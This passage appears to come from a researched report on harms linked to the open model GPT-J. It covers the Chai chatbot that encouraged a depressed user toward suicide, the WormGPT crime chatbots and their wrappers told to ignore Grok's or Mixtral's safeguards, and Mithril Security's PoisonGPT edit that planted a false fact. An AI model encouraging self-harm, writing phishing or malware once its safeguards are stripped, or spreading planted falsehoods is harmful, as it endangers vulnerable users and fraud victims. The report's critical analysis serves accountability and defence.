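De Standaard's reporters had created a chatbot named Shirley on the app and pretended to be depressed. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, then encouraged suicide. They sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, one of Chai's founders, who replied that the chatbots were "meant to be friends" and that his very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning, which the app would now show when a user mentioned suicide, urging them to contact an aid organisation. He said the warning had been live since Monday, the day before La Libre's story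 appeared.

William Beauchamp, Chai's other founder, told Vice that the company had worked on the warning "around the clock" from the moment it heard about the death. He supplied a screenshot of a chatbot responding to a question about suicide with a hotline. When Vice then tried the app, it still gave dangerous information about suicide in response to explicit questions.

These tests were small and both sets of journalists were looking for failures, so the results can't show how often the app responded this way to ordinary users. But the tests do show that nothing reliably prevented such responses. In Vice's test, the app displayed a helpline number and the model still produced harmful text.

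### Chai's responsibility and EleutherAI's

Rialan told Vice that it would not be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model for the death, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. His statement is more credible because it went against his company's interest, and the paper supports it by showing that Chai decided what to reward. The researchers also tried their reward model with Pygmalion, a version of GPT-J with different fine-tuning, and found that it lengthened conversations by about the same amount. The gain from selection therefore did not depend on one particular chatbot, although both were descendants of GPT-J.

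Critics on online forums held that EleutherAI shared the responsibility, arguing that both it and Chai had released models without the safety training that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. One wanted EleutherAI to say publicly whether it thought the benefits of its work outweighed the harm. De Ketelaere told Lovens, without singling out EleutherAI, that it was not normal for people to be able to copy an open model endlessly and feed it any data they liked.

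GPT-J made Chai's product easier to build. Chai had only a handful of employees and probably could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. EleutherAI could not cut Chai off, as OpenAI could have done with a similar customer. EleutherAI edited the model card's warning about deployment after La Libre's story, so it is unclear how much of that warning Chai could have read.

Even so, most of the responsibility seems to lie with Chai. Unlike EleutherAI, it could see its users' conversations, and it collected millions of them for training. Once it decided to add a warning, it did so within days. Safety training in GPT-J might have helped a little, since Chai was careless about dangerous replies rather than trying to produce them. But Chai was fine-tuning the model to be less bland, which might have undone that training.

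Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, met the family and called the death "a grave precedent", according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven* (2023). He wanted to establish who was responsible, and said that using a technology could not free "content publishers" from their obligations. That term fits Chai better than EleutherAI, though his published remarks name neither. Michel also set up a working group to propose changes to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. De Ketelaere wanted the law to treat chatbots as high-risk or ban them as an unacceptable risk. The draft placed them in a more lenient category.

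### Official scrutiny of Chai since 2023

In June 2023 Chai published *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, which names "content safeguarding" and the system's robustness and transparency as its three principles. This was a change of emphasis from the March paper, but regulators later found gaps in how Chai protected its users.

English-language coverage mentions no lawsuit against Chai over the death. Other chatbot makers have been sued. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions a 2024 wrongful-death suit over a child who used Character.AI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight US states brought against OpenAI in October 2026.

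Two US senators, Alex Padilla and Peter Welch, wrote to Beauchamp in April 2025 after the suicide of a 14-year-old boy drew attention to companion apps. They asked what safety measures Chai had introduced and when, what data it trained its models on, and how many people it employed to work on safety.

The most detailed official account comes from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which required Chai and three competitors to answer questions about July to September 2025. That period came two and a half years after Rialan sent De Standaard his screenshot. In *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026), eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai's answers are hard to reconcile with that finding, because the company said it passed such messages to a separate model, which supplied "resources and de-escalation".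 eSafety did not test the companies' systems, so it is not clear what a user in distress would have seen.

Chai reported the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on safety, a figure that included engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. It took no action when it found users below its minimum age. It relied on classifying what users intended and had chosen not to use software that tracks the mood of a conversation, which it considered unsuitable for "fiction storytelling".

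Chai told eSafety that by then it was also using a reward model to keep material such as self-harm content and pornography out of the replies of every model it hosted itself. The March 2023 paper had used a reward model only to find the reply most likely to hold a user's attention.

Since March 2026, Australian rules have required companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. Companies that defy an order to comply face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, according to the regulator, eSafety. Chai told eSafety that it had stopped offering free access in Australia as of 8 March 2026, the day before most of the new rules took effect. Australians can still download the app, but they have to pay to chat.

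## WormGPT: a chatbot sold to criminals

On 28 June 2023 a user calling himself "Last" advertised WormGPT on HackForums, a large English-language forum with a busy trade in hacking tools. He presented it as a chatbot for "all sorts of illegal stuff". He later said that it ran on GPT-J, though no outsider seems to have confirmed this. The service closed after about six weeks, but other sellers have kept using its name for chatbots that run on other models.

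### The offer and its price

Last had first mentioned the project on HackForums in March. Sancho and Ciancaglini's *Hype vs. Reality* lists his promises as fast replies of any length, privacy and no censorship. In July he also began advertising it on Exploit, a Russian-speaking crime forum.

Sources disagree about the price. Sancho and Ciancaglini, of the security company Trend Micro, give €100 a month, €550 a year and €5,000 for a private installation. Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, puts the monthly price at €60 to €100. There may have been more than one seller. According to Outpost24's *Dark AI tools*, someone called darkstux, probably the project's developer, charged $90 a month through a separate channel on the messaging app Telegram. Last told his own customers that everyone else offering WormGPT was a reseller or a scammer.

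### SlashNext's test

WormGPT became widely known in July, when the security company SlashNext tested it. Daniel Kelley, a former criminal hacker working with the company, described the test in a post reprinted as Security Boulevard's *WormGPT*. He was interested in business email compromise, a fraud in which a message faked to look like it came from a boss or supplier tricks an employee into paying. A fraudster who writes poor English may need help making such a message convincing, but commercial chatbots typically refuse to give it, as Warminsky explains in *By criminals, for criminals*.

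Kelley asked WormGPT for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fraudulent invoice. He called the result "remarkably persuasive" and "strategically cunning". His judgment was based on one email, and he reported no comparison with emails written by people or other chatbots. Two commenters on the news site Krebs on Security (2023) thought the email was an obvious fake. Neither opinion shows how often such an email would deceive an employee. SlashNext sells protection against this kind of fraud, and Kelley's post ended by offering a demonstration of its product.

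The post contains no count of victims or attacks, so it can't support claims that WormGPT had thousands of victims. Some coverage went well beyond the post. The headline of Mahirova's 2023 article *What is Worm GPT?* linked the chatbot to a "recent wave of cyberattacks", but the article didn't identify any attacks. A figure of more than 3,000 "successful users" circulated that summer, but Sancho and Ciancaglini found it in advertisements for a rival seller's AI services, where it referred to customers.

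Kelley's post also suggests that fraudsters could manage without WormGPT. He reproduced a forum discussion in which a criminal recommended writing an email in one's own language, translating it and having ChatGPT polish the result. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminal AI tool WormGPT produces ‘unsettling’ results*, Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, expected chatbots like WormGPT to make phishing more convincing, but said WormGPT still lacked many features that business email compromise requires.

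### The evidence for GPT-J

Kelley wrote that WormGPT was based on GPT-J but did not explain how he knew. The best evidence comes from an interview by the journalist Brian Krebs, who followed Last's old usernames to the man behind the account, Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais said the service had used "the GPT-J 6B model" since its launch but declined to discuss where its language models came from. Last named GPT-J again when he closed the service. Simonovich later repeated the claim as fact, while Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that WormGPT was "reportedly" built on GPT-J.

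Morais may not have known every technical detail. He told Krebs that only 30 to 35% of the work was his, and Outpost24 concluded that he was just the seller.

Even so, the claim is plausible. GPT-J was two years old and no longer impressive, so a seller lying about the underlying model would probably have named a better one. GPT-J also suited criminal use because EleutherAI had never trained it to refuse requests. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought WormGPT was "most likely" the only real custom model mentioned on HackForums.

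There are also reasons to doubt Last's account. He had a motive to claim he had his own model, because customers could try to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules without paying him. He also advertised support for "multiple AI models" and replies of unlimited length, but GPT-J can process only 2,048 tokens at once. Software can work around that limit by dropping earlier text, but the model can then no longer use that text.

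Last said he had trained WormGPT on material about malware, but he never disclosed the dataset. Morais called its size "the game changer". In the same answer, he said that anyone who tested WormGPT would see "no difference from any other uncensored AI", or even from ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed. If so, the special training had achieved little.

On 21 July a customer posted the web address through which WormGPT received its requests. Outpost24 found that it required no password, so for a short time anyone with the address could use the chatbot for free. This gave outsiders a good opportunity to investigate which model WormGPT used, but no one seems to have published such an analysis.

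### New restrictions and a sudden closure

Morais told Krebs on Security that about 200 customers had paid. He also said he wanted to market WormGPT as "uncensored" rather than criminal, and that he had blocked requests about murder, kidnapping, drug trafficking, child sexual abuse material, ransomware and financial crime. He was trying to block business email compromise too, but WormGPT would still write such emails, though usually incomplete ones. But in late July, as Last, he was still advertising to forum users that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

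Krebs published the interview, with Morais's name, on 8 August. That day or the next, Last announced the end of the project and blamed the publicity. Some customers had bought licences for a year or for life.

In a farewell message quoted by Outpost24, Last wrote that anyone could get the same results as WormGPT's, or better, from ChatGPT by using a well-known method to bypass its safeguards, and similar results by using GPT-J directly. He had little left to sell by then, which makes this statement more believable than his advertisements. If it is accurate, GPT-J added little risk by mid-2023, at least from people who could set up the model or get around ChatGPT's rules.

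In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Liao and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington found two cryptocurrency addresses that they attributed to WormGPT. The addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023, so money was still arriving a month after the closure. The researchers paid for access but never got it, and other buyers reported the same problem on forums.

This money may not have gone to Morais or his partners. The study's references include a WormGPT storefront titled "WormGPT v4 is here!", which suggests that the researchers may have paid a copycat. That would also explain why they received nothing. The payments don't confirm Morais's figure of 200 customers, though he may have collected money in other ways.

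### What similar services could do

Lin and colleagues tested nine services similar to WormGPT, though not WormGPT itself, and 198 free chatbots that people had set up for criminal purposes on two public platforms. They identified eight underlying models, and GPT-J was not among them. Of the free chatbots, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One of the other models, Pygmalion-13B, has almost the same name as the version of GPT-J that Chai tested, but its developers built it from Meta's Llama.

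Three services did not clearly reveal which models they used, so the researchers trained a classifier to identify the model behind a piece of text, using 15,114 answers from six candidates, including GPT-J. In tests on answers whose source they knew, the classifier had a precision and recall of 0.87. It matched all three services to models other than GPT-J. The same method might have settled which model WormGPT used if the researchers had obtained access to it.

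To test how convincing the services' emails were, the researchers recruited 83 people online and showed each nine emails. Some came from the criminal chatbots, some were phishing emails collected before the release of GPT-3.5, and some were genuine business emails.

| Type of email | Judged to be phishing |
|---|---|
| Written by a criminal chatbot | 78% (192 of 246) |
| Older phishing email | 69% (174 of 251) |
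| Genuine email | 37% (93 of 250) |

The chatbots' emails therefore aroused more suspicion than the older ones. About three quarters of them urgently demanded account details, a payment or something similar, compared with 30% of the older emails, which more often invited the reader to reply or open a document. The researchers took their requests to the chatbots from the sellers' advertisements, so some of the gap may reflect what the researchers asked for rather than how well the chatbots wrote. They also removed sender addresses and links, which people normally use to spot a fake. The difference in suspicion is modest, but this is better evidence than SlashNext's single email, which suggested the opposite.

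The results varied widely between services, and a higher price did not mean better quality. WolfGPT was the best at writing emails. Its messages were short, and two thirds of them were readable and got past a spam filter, compared with at most 27% for any other service. The services were worse at attacking specific software. Of the programs they wrote to exploit two known flaws in a call-centre system, 22 would run, but none successfully exploited either flaw.

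Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that criminals had used such output. They compared the services' phishing emails with 71 real ones reported since November 2022, and their fake web pages with more than 36,000 real ones, and found no close match. But 71 emails is a small sample, and the same chatbot can word a message differently every time, so criminals could still have been using the services.

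On 4 January 2024, OpenAI withdrew the older models that WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT depended on, and all three stopped working. EleutherAI could not have shut down WormGPT in this way.

### The name after GPT-J

By September 2023 scammers were trying to cheat would-be WormGPT customers. *WormGPT-mimicking phishing scams surface on the Darknet* (2023), from the security company Kaspersky, describes websites that appeared to sell fake access, some of which demanded payment for a "trial".

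Later sellers did offer working chatbots. Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, tested two that used the WormGPT name, one advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Both wrote phishing emails and password-stealing programs on request. He then got them to reveal the hidden instructions their sellers had given them.

The February chatbot identified its model as Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and its instructions were to ignore Grok's safeguards. Simonovich concluded that it was a wrapper, software that passes customers' requests to someone else's model. The October chatbot's instructions were not to answer as the "standard Mixtral model", and it gave technical details that fitted Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI.

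A chatbot can be wrong about which model it runs on, so its answer is weak evidence. The hidden instructions are stronger evidence, because the seller wrote them to control the model and did not intend customers to see them. Neither xAI nor Mistral AI replied to CyberScoop's questions for *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. xAI can close the account of a customer who uses Grok through its servers, but Mistral AI cannot cut off someone who runs Mixtral on their own computer, because Mixtral is an open-weight model like GPT-J.

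Around 27 September 2025, sellers began advertising another version, which Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4. It cost $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access, far less than the original. Its Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, though they weren't necessarily customers. When Unit 42 tested WormGPT 4, it produced a ransom note and a simple but working program for locking a victim's files. The developers would not say which model they used or whether they had trained it themselves.

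Sellers' claims to have their own models have generally proved unreliable. In their review of 2025, *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho found no criminal service running a homegrown model. They reason that bypassing the safeguards of a commercial model is much cheaper than building a competitive one. Unit 42 described KawaiiGPT, a free rival to WormGPT, as a purpose-built malicious model, but Ciancaglini and Sancho identified it as a wrapper around commercial models, including Google's Gemini. They also found a site using the WormGPT name that claimed to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors for a new model, a figure they treated with suspicion.

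By June 2026, "WormGPT" had become a generic label for unrestricted chatbots. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) reports that the current versions share no code with the original and are often wrappers around models such as Grok or Mixtral. Criminals also buy stolen accounts for ordinary AI services, which give them better models than GPT-J without a special chatbot.

### PoisonGPT and false provenance

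WormGPT's customers had to trust a seller about which model they were getting. People who download free models can face a similar problem, as the company Mithril Security demonstrated with GPT-J in July 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering the model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, while leaving its other answers largely unchanged. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

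They used a technique called Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a single table of weights, W, inside the model. It adds the product of two vectors, a and b, so that for an input x the altered part of the model computes

(W + abᵀ)x = Wx + a(b · x).

The editor chooses b so that b · x is large when x represents the first man on the moon, and chooses a so that the addition pushes the answer towards Gagarin. For unrelated subjects, b · x is close to zero, so the output barely changes.

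Huynh and Hardouin argued that standard tests would miss such an edit, and reported that the altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen differed from the original's by only 0.1%. But ToxiGen tests for toxicity, so it was unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon. A direct question would have exposed the edit, but nobody can check every fact a model might have wrong.

Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged that the impersonation was less of a threat. Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's administrators upload files under the group's real name, so the trick relied on users overlooking a missing letter. According to an article excerpted in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril Security revealed what it had done. Mithril Security was also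 promoting its own product for proving where a model came from.

PoisonGPT endangered people who trusted EleutherAI's name, whereas WormGPT's customers knew they were buying a tool for crime. The original GPT-J was public, so a suspicious user could have compared its files with PoisonGPT's and found that they differed. But someone who had not noticed the missing "h" would have had little reason to check.
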